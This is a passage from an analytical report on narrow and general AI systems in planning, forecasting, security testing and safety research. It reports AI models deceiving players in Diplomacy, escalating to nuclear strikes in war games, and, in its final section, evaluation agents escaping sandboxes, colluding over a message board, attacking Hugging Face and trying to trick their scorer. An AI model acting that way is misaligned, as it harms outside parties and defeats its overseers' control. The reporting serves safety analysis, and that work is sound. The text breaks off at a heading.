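| A person | Cicero | 1.2% |
| A person | Another person | 1.5% |

These rates are rough. When the researchers checked a sample, only about half of the flagged messages were real broken commitments, and the program had missed about three in ten of the real ones. It also couldn't detect vaguer deceptions, such as agreeing to an alliance and then betraying the ally. Still, Cicero seems to have broken its word less often than people did. Players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from people.

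Limiting Cicero to one game therefore did not prevent deception within the game. Diplomacy rewards a well-timed betrayal, and a planner that searches for winning moves will find some. Tying the messages to the plan probably helped, but developers could make the same design choice for a general model. The narrow domain mainly limited the damage, since the deceived players lost pieces on a board. A system that only negotiated supply contracts would be just as narrow, but its broken promises would cost people money.

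### General models in a nuclear crisis

More recent studies have put general-purpose language models in charge of simulated countries in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

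Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises both studies and considers most such work too simple to show how reputation and learning affect a long crisis. Payne, who works at King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. A turn had three stages:

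1. The model assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced a public signal and chose a private action, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Both sides acted at the same time. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident.

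In 95% of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its median peak on the escalation scale, which ends at 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. A score of 175 means a country is making a show of its nuclear forces, and 850 means it is threatening a strategic nuclear strike.

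The rules of the game may explain part of this. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession would therefore lose territory whenever its opponent chose a more escalatory action. Nuclear strikes weakened the forces of both sides, but none of the victory conditions depended on the number of deaths. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they had a chance to notice which actions gained territory.

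The briefings may also have encouraged aggression. They described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some models justified an attack by quoting the scenario's warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same briefings, so the briefings cannot fully explain the aggression. In the same alliance scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash reached the level of strategic threats within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

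No people played Payne's game, so it is hard to tell whether the models were more warlike than human players would have been under these rules. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, and that newer models would soon replace the ones tested. The results are therefore a poor forecast of what a government or an AI adviser would do in a real crisis.

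They are better evidence that a model's advice can depend heavily on how someone frames the problem. A developer testing the flood planner should give it the same problem twice, once with a council vote tomorrow and once with no vote scheduled, and check whether it recommends the same plans.

The simulation also shows that a model's actions can diverge from its messages when nothing requires those messages to match its plans. When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, where nuclear threats begin, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than its signals.

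War games of this kind may soon help test real plans. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that the US Air Force intends to use AI for both sides of its games. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, said that the fog of war was "not something we really know how to incorporate", and suggested that AI versions of commanders might help. But if one model writes a plan and a similar model plays the enemy, a good result may only show that the plan works against that model.

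### Software that offers options

The Air Force has also run trials closer to Drexler's military example, in which an AI system suggests plans and commanders choose. In its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), companies test software with serving personnel in Las Vegas.

The second experiment, in summer 2025, tested AI software on matching weapons to targets. A Space Force general told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's suggestions would not have worked, such as using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

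The U.S. Air Force reported that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that share to more than 90%. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. No commander could read 300 plans in the time available, so more software would be needed to select which ones to show.

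The third experiment, in September 2025, set broader problems, such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. It produced the most widely reported figures:

| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Share that were "viable and tactically valid" | 48% | 97%, for the best program |

The figures come from the organisation that ran the trial. Henley published them in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* for an Air Force public affairs office, without explaining who judged the courses of action or by what criteria. The comparison is also between the best program and typical human performance, although the best people presumably did better than 48%.

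Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, gave further caveats to Breaking Defense for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare.
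- People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background. Some of the people forgot or misremembered it under pressure.
- The developers of the best program had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text beforehand so that the program could use them.
- None of the programs was ready for operational use.

This experiment also did not fully test for the kind of mistake that had spoiled options in the previous one. Henley reports that the simulation could not properly include weather, so staff added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A program that scored 97% could therefore still choose a weapon unsuited to cloudy weather.

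The 2026 trials have produced less public data. After a larger experiment in May, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was continuing and that early trends again showed faster decisions. Another DASH experiment followed in July. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions measurements of the operators' workload but gives no figures for speed or valid options.

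These trials show that software can do one bounded part of planning quickly. The Air Force did not identify the companies or compare their programs by type, so the trials don't show whether a narrow model does it better than a general one. The trials also concern decisions that people make within an hour, which Drexler would call tactical and which are very different from planning a 20-year flood defence programme.

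### Whether people check the options

People can keep the final decision and still approve whatever the software suggests. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third experiment, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust in the system. She saw them as a starting point, which suggests that she was checking them. By contrast, The War Zone describes an older DARPA test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

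Neither story shows how well people can tell a good option from a bad one. Even at 97%, checking matters. If faults are independent, the chance that a list of ten options contains at least one bad one is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. At 70%, nearly every list would contain one. The Air Force could measure how well people check by planting options with known faults and counting how many the operators approve. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports such a count.

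The Diplomacy experiment includes a similar count, but for messages from opponents. Players had to say whether each message they received was a lie. They told one another 45 lies and caught five, while marking 162 messages from other people as lies. So asking people to check everything doesn't ensure that they will find the faults.

The players did not simply follow the machine either. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a suggestion as persuasive if the other player adopted it and had not already planned to do so. People persuaded one another in 21.1% of their attempts, and Cicero persuaded them in 10.9%. However, these players knew that a machine was among their opponents. Staff officers have more reason to trust a program that their own side supplied, and a current language model may also be far more persuasive than one from 2022.

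### Forecasting as a separate job

Forecasting is one part of planning that can be scored reliably. Before the city chooses between its flood defences, it needs to know how likely a serious flood is in the next few years. A system can give a single probability and do nothing more, and planners can eventually check its forecasts against what happened.

The usual measure is the Brier score. If *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one forecast is

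(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a flood an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the flood happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The ForecastBench benchmark uses this measure to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters led by 0.017 points, and the institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026. By July 2026, it had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this had probably already happened. It warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation.

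Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) disputes claims of parity, noting that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecaster median on a preliminary table in March 2026, but only one still was in April. On questions taken from prediction markets, it gives superforecasters a score of about 0.039 and the best AI 0.059. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, and its figures are older than the institute's July report.

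On those market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which they can copy, so Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, asks whether anyone improves on it. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecaster median was one of the two that came close, so an AI forecaster that matches that median may add little to a market price. Most planning questions, however, have no market.

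A general model can make forecasts inside a fixed procedure. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a system in which a general language model looks for evidence step by step. After each step, the model updates a probability and a short written summary of the evidence, instead of keeping every document it finds. Murphy reports state-of-the-art results on ForecastBench, but these results don't show whether a narrow model could do as well.

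To choose between plans X and Y, the city needs to know how each would turn out, as well as having a good forecast. As with Drexler's rule for scoring advisers, it will never see the result of the plan it rejects. A system with an excellent record on questions about floods and elections could still be wrong about plan Y, and nobody would find out if the city rejected that plan.

### Leaving the decision with people

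The DASH experiments suggest that planning can be fast even with a person in charge. If software can produce courses of action in one minute instead of 19, operators can spend the other 18 comparing them, whereas a city council has months to compare its options.

Payne's simulation adds a reason not to let models make the decision, since a change of scenario could turn a cautious model into an aggressive one. But it also shows that leaving the final choice to a commander might protect people very little. The models in the simulation never chose a concession. A model used as an adviser might also leave concessions off its list of options, and the commander would then be choosing only among kinds of escalation. Developers could require every list to include a concession and the option of doing nothing, and could ask several different models for suggestions.

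None of these trials tested whether people choosing from a machine's list of options make better decisions than the machine would make alone. An experiment could give the same problems to people working alone, people choosing from options generated by software, and software that makes the choice itself. Judges who didn't know how each decision was made would then rate them. To test bounded systems, the experimenters would also have to repeat the experiment with both narrow and general models, and include some bad options to see who noticed them.

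## Competitions and controlled tests: red-team testing and safety research

Red-team testing of software is easier to score than strategic planning, because organisers can plant faults in a program and count how many a system finds. DARPA did this in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automatic systems that find and repair software faults. The final, in August 2025, was the largest test of such purpose-built systems until then.

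### The AI Cyber Challenge

The contest drew 42 teams, and seven reached the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *SoK*, using the teams' code and the organisers' records. Several of these researchers belonged to the winning team, so they have an interest in how the systems are judged.

Each finalist had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Its system worked without human help for about 143 hours on the kind of open-source software that hospitals and public utilities depend on. The scored projects contained 63 planted faults, most of them modelled on real past faults.

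The systems differed a great deal, but most of them combined conventional program analysis with language models in roughly this way:

1. A fuzzer, which is a conventional program, feeds the software huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. A language model helps by writing inputs in complicated formats that random changes would hardly ever produce.
2. When the software crashes, the system keeps the input as proof that the fault exists.
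3. A language model looks for the cause and writes a repair, called a patch.
4. The system rebuilds the software, tries the same input again and usually runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, it returns to step 3.
5. It submits the patch together with the proof.

A proof earned at most two points and a patch at most six. Late submissions lost up to half their value, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its total.

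DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted faults (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Some older accounts of the final give 77% and 61%, because DARPA first announced 70 planted faults and later corrected the total to 63.

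DARPA compares an average cost of about $152 per task with the rewards that companies pay people for reporting faults, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a "task" was one successful submission, such as a proof or a patch, so finding and repairing one fault could take several tasks.

Total spending was $359,000, according to the presentation, or about $6,600 for each planted fault found. That overstates the cost of normal use, because seven teams were searching the same code. The winning system, Atlantis, cost $103,300 to run and submitted 31 correct patches, or about $3,300 per patch if the whole cost is assigned to patches. Of the $359,000, only $82,000 went on language models, and most of the rest went on ordinary computing.

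The systems also found faults that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 just after the final, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. DARPA then paid the finalists to look for more, and by March 2026 they had found 83, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### What the specialised parts contributed

The finalists built their systems for one job, but the language models inside them were mostly general-purpose. About 94% of the spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Only one team used a model it had fine-tuned for the contest, and it used that model to find relevant code for the other models.

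To see which faults the available techniques could handle, Zhang and colleagues ran three simpler methods on the same 63 planted faults, three times each:

| Method | Job | Successes, out of 63 | Patches that passed every automatic test but were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer without a language model | Find the fault | 34 | Does not apply |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | Repair the fault | 33 | 20 |
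| MultiRetrieval, a small agent built for patching | Repair the fault | 31 | 26 |

A fuzzer, which is narrow in the strictest sense, found more than half the faults by itself. It found 30 of the 40 faults in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, which often need more elaborately structured inputs. Six of the seven contest systems each found between 7 and 16 faults that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models.

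The two patching agents used the same general model, which predated the final, and both received an input that triggered the fault. The purpose-built agent did slightly worse than the general one, so designing a system for a single job does not by itself improve it much.

The wrong patches are more worrying. One patch to an image program stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of the picture. Such patches had passed the automatic tests, so two security experts had to read them to find the errors. If a company repaired its pump software this way, the software might stop crashing but run the pumps at the wrong speed.

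Atlantis and Buttercup, which placed first and second in the contest, got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong, compared with 38% for Claude Code and 46% for MultiRetrieval. They tested each patch against more inputs before submitting it, and had a language model review failed attempts. The comparison favours them somewhat, because contest systems could choose which patches to submit. A third system, Artiphishell, submitted only 11 patches, all of them correct.

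The final ranking depended heavily on keeping the systems running. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled the second- and third-placed systems for the rest of the contest. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied the simple methods in the table reliably would have finished in the top three. The scores therefore measure engineering at least as much as artificial intelligence and cannot show which technical approach was best.

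### General models in 2026

By spring 2026, general models had become much better at security work. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73% success rate on AISI's expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

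AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Nobody was defending these networks, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the models would do against a well-defended network.

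Attacking a simulated network is a different job from finding and repairing faults in code, so these scores can't be set against those from DARPA's contest. A closer comparison comes from Anthropic's own use of Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the counts up to 22 May 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
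| Possible faults reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,726 |
| Acknowledged by the projects' maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixed in the projects themselves | 97 |

The firms checked only about 8% of the reported faults, and almost 91% of those were real. The rate for the other 92% could be lower if Anthropic sent the most promising ones first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* similarly argues that outsiders can learn little from the showcased examples unless they know how many false alarms the unfiltered output contained.

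Anthropic blames the small number of fixes on a shortage of people to check the work. Finding faults faster does not help much if nobody reads the reports for months. Partly for this reason, DARPA's contest gave more points for patches than for proofs that a fault exists, though someone must still check a doubtful patch.

Mythos's results vary widely from project to project. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), gives two cases. Mythos found 271 of the 423 security faults that Firefox's developers fixed in April 2026, but only one minor fault in cURL, a program for transferring data. The reviewer points out that cURL is small in scope and that its developers had already used several other AI scanners, which had found a dozen or more faults.

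The review also quotes Anthropic's statement that it did not train Mythos specifically for this work. Anthropic says the ability emerged from general progress in programming, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting faults. If so, this supports Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars for one of the pairs of skills that matter most here. However, the evidence is the developer's own account, and nobody has tested it by training a second model on repair alone.

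Anthropic responded by limiting who could use the model rather than what it could do. It says it gave selected companies and open-source developers access first so that they could fix important systems before similar models became widely available. Such a limit is effective only until another developer releases a comparable model without one.

### Checking a passage and searching a program

Stanislav Fort, the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, argues that this work doesn't need a model like Mythos. AISLE sells a system that uses a variety of models to find and fix software faults, so he gains if customers agree.

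In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight cheaper models on two of the faults that Anthropic had publicised, one in the operating system FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. He extracted the relevant code and showed it to each model. All eight recognised the FreeBSD fault, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD fault was much harder. One model explained it completely and another came close.

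Fort acknowledges that this did not test whether the models could find the faults unaided. The penetration tester adds that the prompts contained hints, and that the OpenBSD prompt pointed to the kind of arithmetic behind the fault.

Fort also showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, they reported a fault that was no longer there. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

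False alarms hardly matter when somebody hands a model one suspect passage, but they matter enormously when it searches a whole program. Let *q* be the share of passages that contain a fault, *s* the share of faulty passages that the model flags and *f* the share of sound passages that it flags by mistake. The share of its warnings that are real is then

*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

Suppose that the software in a pump has 10,000 passages, of which five are faulty. A model that catches all five but also flags 10% of the sound ones produces about 1,005 warnings, and only one in 200 is real. When a tester has chosen a passage because it is faulty, *q* is 1 and every warning is correct, however high *f* may be. (The repaired FreeBSD code is probably harder than average, since it still looks very much like the faulty version, so a false alarm rate of 12 in 18 would be too pessimistic for ordinary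 code.)

Other testers gave the models more code to search. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a test in which five general models each had eight runs to find the fault in a file. Semgrep sells code scanners, so it too has a commercial interest. The penetration tester reports that no model found either fault when given the whole file, and that they mostly failed even when Semgrep told them which function to read.

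Yet The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models Semgrep tested, reproduced the OpenBSD fault in all three runs of a separate test by Vidoc. GPT-5.4 missed it every time. The instructions and software around a model evidently strongly affect its results, so a result from one set-up is a poor guide to results in another.

### A small model in a bounded scanner

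Fort then built a scanner that searches whole programs in three stages, described in *System Over Model*. It first has a cheap model write a short briefing on each file, then makes a second request to look for faults, and finally runs several more rounds that try to reject each finding. The scanner can only search the program's text, it cannot run code, and the model does not decide which file to read next. It is therefore tightly bounded, and has much less opportunity to leave its assigned scope than the agents that have done so in other security tests.

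The extra stages made a large difference on the FreeBSD fault. Three models took part in both of Fort's tests, with three runs on each version of the code:

| Model | Isolated passage: fault found | Isolated passage: false alarm after repair | Scanner, whole file: fault found | Scanner, whole file: false alarm after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
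| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With the smallest model, the scanner removed all the false alarms and missed the fault once. Three runs are very few, but one would expect this pattern from a strict second reading. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent tester clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open models, and at first both appeared to miss the fault.

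Fort also ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The scan covered about 35,000 files in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks, but many were wrong. Fort sorted them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed at least one by the time Fort wrote about the results.

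All the requests to the small models, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests in the table, cost less than $100 in total, excluding the time people spent reviewing the findings. Anthropic put the cost of a thousand Mythos runs on OpenBSD at under $20,000, for several dozen findings. The two figures cover different searches with different results, but the small models would still be far cheaper after a large correction for those differences.

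The scanner's prompts suit only a few common types of fault in C and related languages, and Fort expects it to miss many of the more complicated faults that his company's full system finds. The penetration tester does not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD fault with it.

GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-OSS-20b are also small general-purpose models. Fort's results are good evidence that a bounded system can do much of this work without a frontier model, but he did not test whether a model competent only in code would be enough.

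Specialisation may help more when a system searches for one type of fault at a time. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* tested models only on faults that let one user open another user's records. Mythos came 15th of 17 in the share of known faults it found, and an open model costing $4.29 a run beat it. But Semgrep used a language model to score the Mythos results and exact matching to score the others, and Mythos was searching for many types of fault at once.

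Unusual software is another possible opening for specialised systems. Schneier on Security suggests that Mythos is probably weakest on programs unlike its training data, such as industrial controls and the software inside medical devices. A company that makes pumps knows its own controllers better than any general model does, and could put that knowledge into a scanner. (The penetration tester notes that Bruce Schneier, who writes the site, advises AISLE.)

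### Testing AI models

Red-team testing of an AI model usually has the same parts as Fort's scanner: something that produces candidates, something that scores them and people who check the results. Suppose that a city wants to know whether its flood planner changes its advice for bad reasons, such as the date of a council vote:

1. An automated tester writes 1,000 planning problems, each in two versions, with and without an imminent vote.
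2. The planner answers both versions.
3. A judge, which may be a simple program or another AI model, scores how far the two answers differ.
4. People read the cases with the largest differences and decide which are real failures. They also read a random sample of the others, to estimate how many the judge missed.

The formula for false alarms also applies here. If 20 of the 1,000 problems expose a real failure, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, people will have to read 67 cases to find 18 failures, which is still far better than reading all 1,000.

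How narrow the judge can be depends on the failure. If the planner picks from a numbered list of plans, an ordinary program can compare the numbers. If the planner writes ten pages of advice, the judge has to understand flood defences and English, and its mistakes will be harder to notice. The AI judges in NVIDIA's mathematics system, for example, rated its proofs higher than the official graders did.

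Developers can train a tester for one purpose by rewarding it whenever the judge reports a failure. The tester should learn to find that failure quickly and cheaply, which suits a company that wants to repeat the same test after every update. But it can also score well by writing many variations of one successful case, or by finding problems the judge gets wrong. It is also not rewarded for reporting a different failure it comes across, such as a planner that leaves out cheap options.

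A general auditing agent can follow up an odd answer. In 2025 Anthropic built such agents from its Claude models, gave them tools for questioning and analysing another model, and tested them on models in which researchers had planted problems. As in DARPA's contest, the researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the problems. This method has the same drawback as the contest, because problems that arise by accident in training may be harder to recognise than planted ones.

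To compare the two kinds of tester fairly, researchers would give both the same budget and plant two sets of failures, one similar to those the specialised tester was trained on and one unlike them. The specialised tester would probably do better on the first set and the general agent on the second. How much a developer should rely on each then depends on how well the developer already knows what can go wrong.

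Both kinds of test may still cover too little. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI testing concentrates on flaws in the model and neglects the organisation, software and people around it. They trace red-team testing to military exercises meant to challenge a plan's assumptions. After the 1973 war, for example, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view.

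Majumdar and colleagues propose that red-team testing begin before anyone builds the system and continue until its retirement. For the flood planner, a red team would first ask whether the city needs AI for this job. Later it would ask whether officials might come to rely on the planner too heavily, and how they would notice if its data were wrong. Answering these questions requires engineers, lawyers, and people who know the river. Majumdar and colleagues think that much of what is now called red-team testing can be structured and automated, and narrow tools have the best chance of succeeding in that part. Their paper proposes a framework and does not measure how many serious failures the broader method would catch.

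### Automating safety research

Safety research is harder to divide than fault-finding, because a researcher often doesn't know beforehand what a good result would look like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested general agents on two research questions from unpublished machine learning papers. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

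Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the original authors may prefer their own way of answering a question. The questions were also about AI in general rather than safety. But the split between engineering and judgement makes sense, because an agent can check its engineering by running the program, but it has no automatic test for whether an experiment answers the question or whether the question was worth asking.

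Mateusz draws a similar line for bounded AI, ruling out alignment research as a whole but allowing subtasks that people can check.

Researchers already use narrow tools for such subtasks. O'Brien and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, used classifiers to filter training data, and other researchers use proof checkers such as Lean. The output of these tools is easy to inspect, and an error in one document or proof does limited damage.

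With all of these aids, people still decide what the research is about. They chose which knowledge to remove, and they have to check that a specification describes safe behaviour, especially if a general agent wrote it.

An agent that writes and runs experiments needs similar checking. Its code can be correct while its test measures the wrong thing, much as a patch can stop a program from crashing but spoil the picture it produces. Researchers can reduce that risk by giving the agent one experiment at a time, with a fixed design and a result that a second researcher can reproduce. The agent would then be a general-purpose model doing a bounded task.

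On the evidence so far, the division of work looks roughly like this:

| Safety task | Role of narrow tools | What still needs a general model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal proof | Do it | People check that the specification describes what they want |
| Sorting documents by subject | Do it, once trained | A general model often supplies the labels |
| Finding crashes in C programs | Do much of it | A language model finds many of the rest |
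| Finding faults that need elaborate inputs | Assist | A language model works out the inputs |
| Searching a large program | Assist by testing suspected faults | Small general models can read every file; people or stronger models check the findings |
| Repairing faults | Assist by testing each repair | A general model writes the patch, and a person looks for errors that the tests miss |
| Testing an AI model for a known failure | Do it when a simple rule can score the answers | A general model judges long or varied answers |
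| Looking for unknown failures in an AI model | Assist by repeating known tests | A general auditing agent explores, and people confirm what it finds |
| Red-team testing of a whole project or plan | Assist with separate technical checks | People from several fields, with general models helping |
| Running a safety experiment | Assist with classification, measurement and proof checking | A general agent does the engineering |
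| Choosing research questions and judging results | Little so far | People; general agents are not yet reliable at this |

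## Incident reports: bounded tasks that did not stay bounded

Testers have to let an AI system attack a target to measure how well it can attack software, and they rely on limits to keep the attack inside the test. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in such tests had acted against real people or organisations. Each agent ran on a general-purpose model and had a bounded task, so the reports give some evidence about which limits fail when such models do narrow work.

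### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case involved ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions allowed agents to use only the weakness named in the task and warned that any other method would fail.

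OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without direct access to the internet. It also meant to keep the agents from communicating with one another. But they could all reach a shared service that supplied software packages.

From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some of which ran for days. By the next day, a few had found flaws in the shared service that let them reach the internet and leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

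On 10 July an agent found, on the public internet, working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. By the following afternoon, about 700 agents were attacking the platform. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

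There had been earlier signs of trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed several of them and failed to act on others:

- In mid-May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note asking other agents for it.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the messages, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
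- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run. The staff on call traced the cause and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- In early July, the agents' activity made the shared service crash. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the people leading the crash response did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI detected the later intrusion on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.

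### Why the agents kept going

Many of the tasks probably had no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without attacking the assigned program, but they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained this way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the scorer, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other runs. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of them.

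OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but the two motives are hard to separate, and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. The attack was pointless either way, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag and the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

The agents were still pursuing a passing score, but on tasks that nobody could pass by the rules. The same could happen with the pump bracket if no aluminium shape can carry the load within the stress limit. A system rewarded only for a passing bracket then has no acceptable way to finish, and may start looking for faults in the simulator. The specification should therefore also accept a report that no shape passed. OpenAI now says it is rewarding models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

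Budgets did not contain the agents either. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board, and it had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow. Each agent's budget limited only that agent. METR describes an agent that concluded its task was impossible and passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Some agents near the end of their budgets gave up their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Many of the conditions that Drexler thought would make collusion easier were present. The agents were nearly identical, were in repeated contact and had a shared memory.

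The instruction to stay within the task had little effect, although many agents referred to it. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent, which no person had authorised to approve anything, posted "GO".

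METR's account has limits. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, notes in a summary with the same title that their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing the effectiveness of safeguards and of OpenAI's planned remedies. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether the remedies will work.

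OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the June alarm had also reached the staff on call, and the run continued. Under a new rule for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule may matter more than the earlier warning.

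### Open connections at Anthropic and AISI

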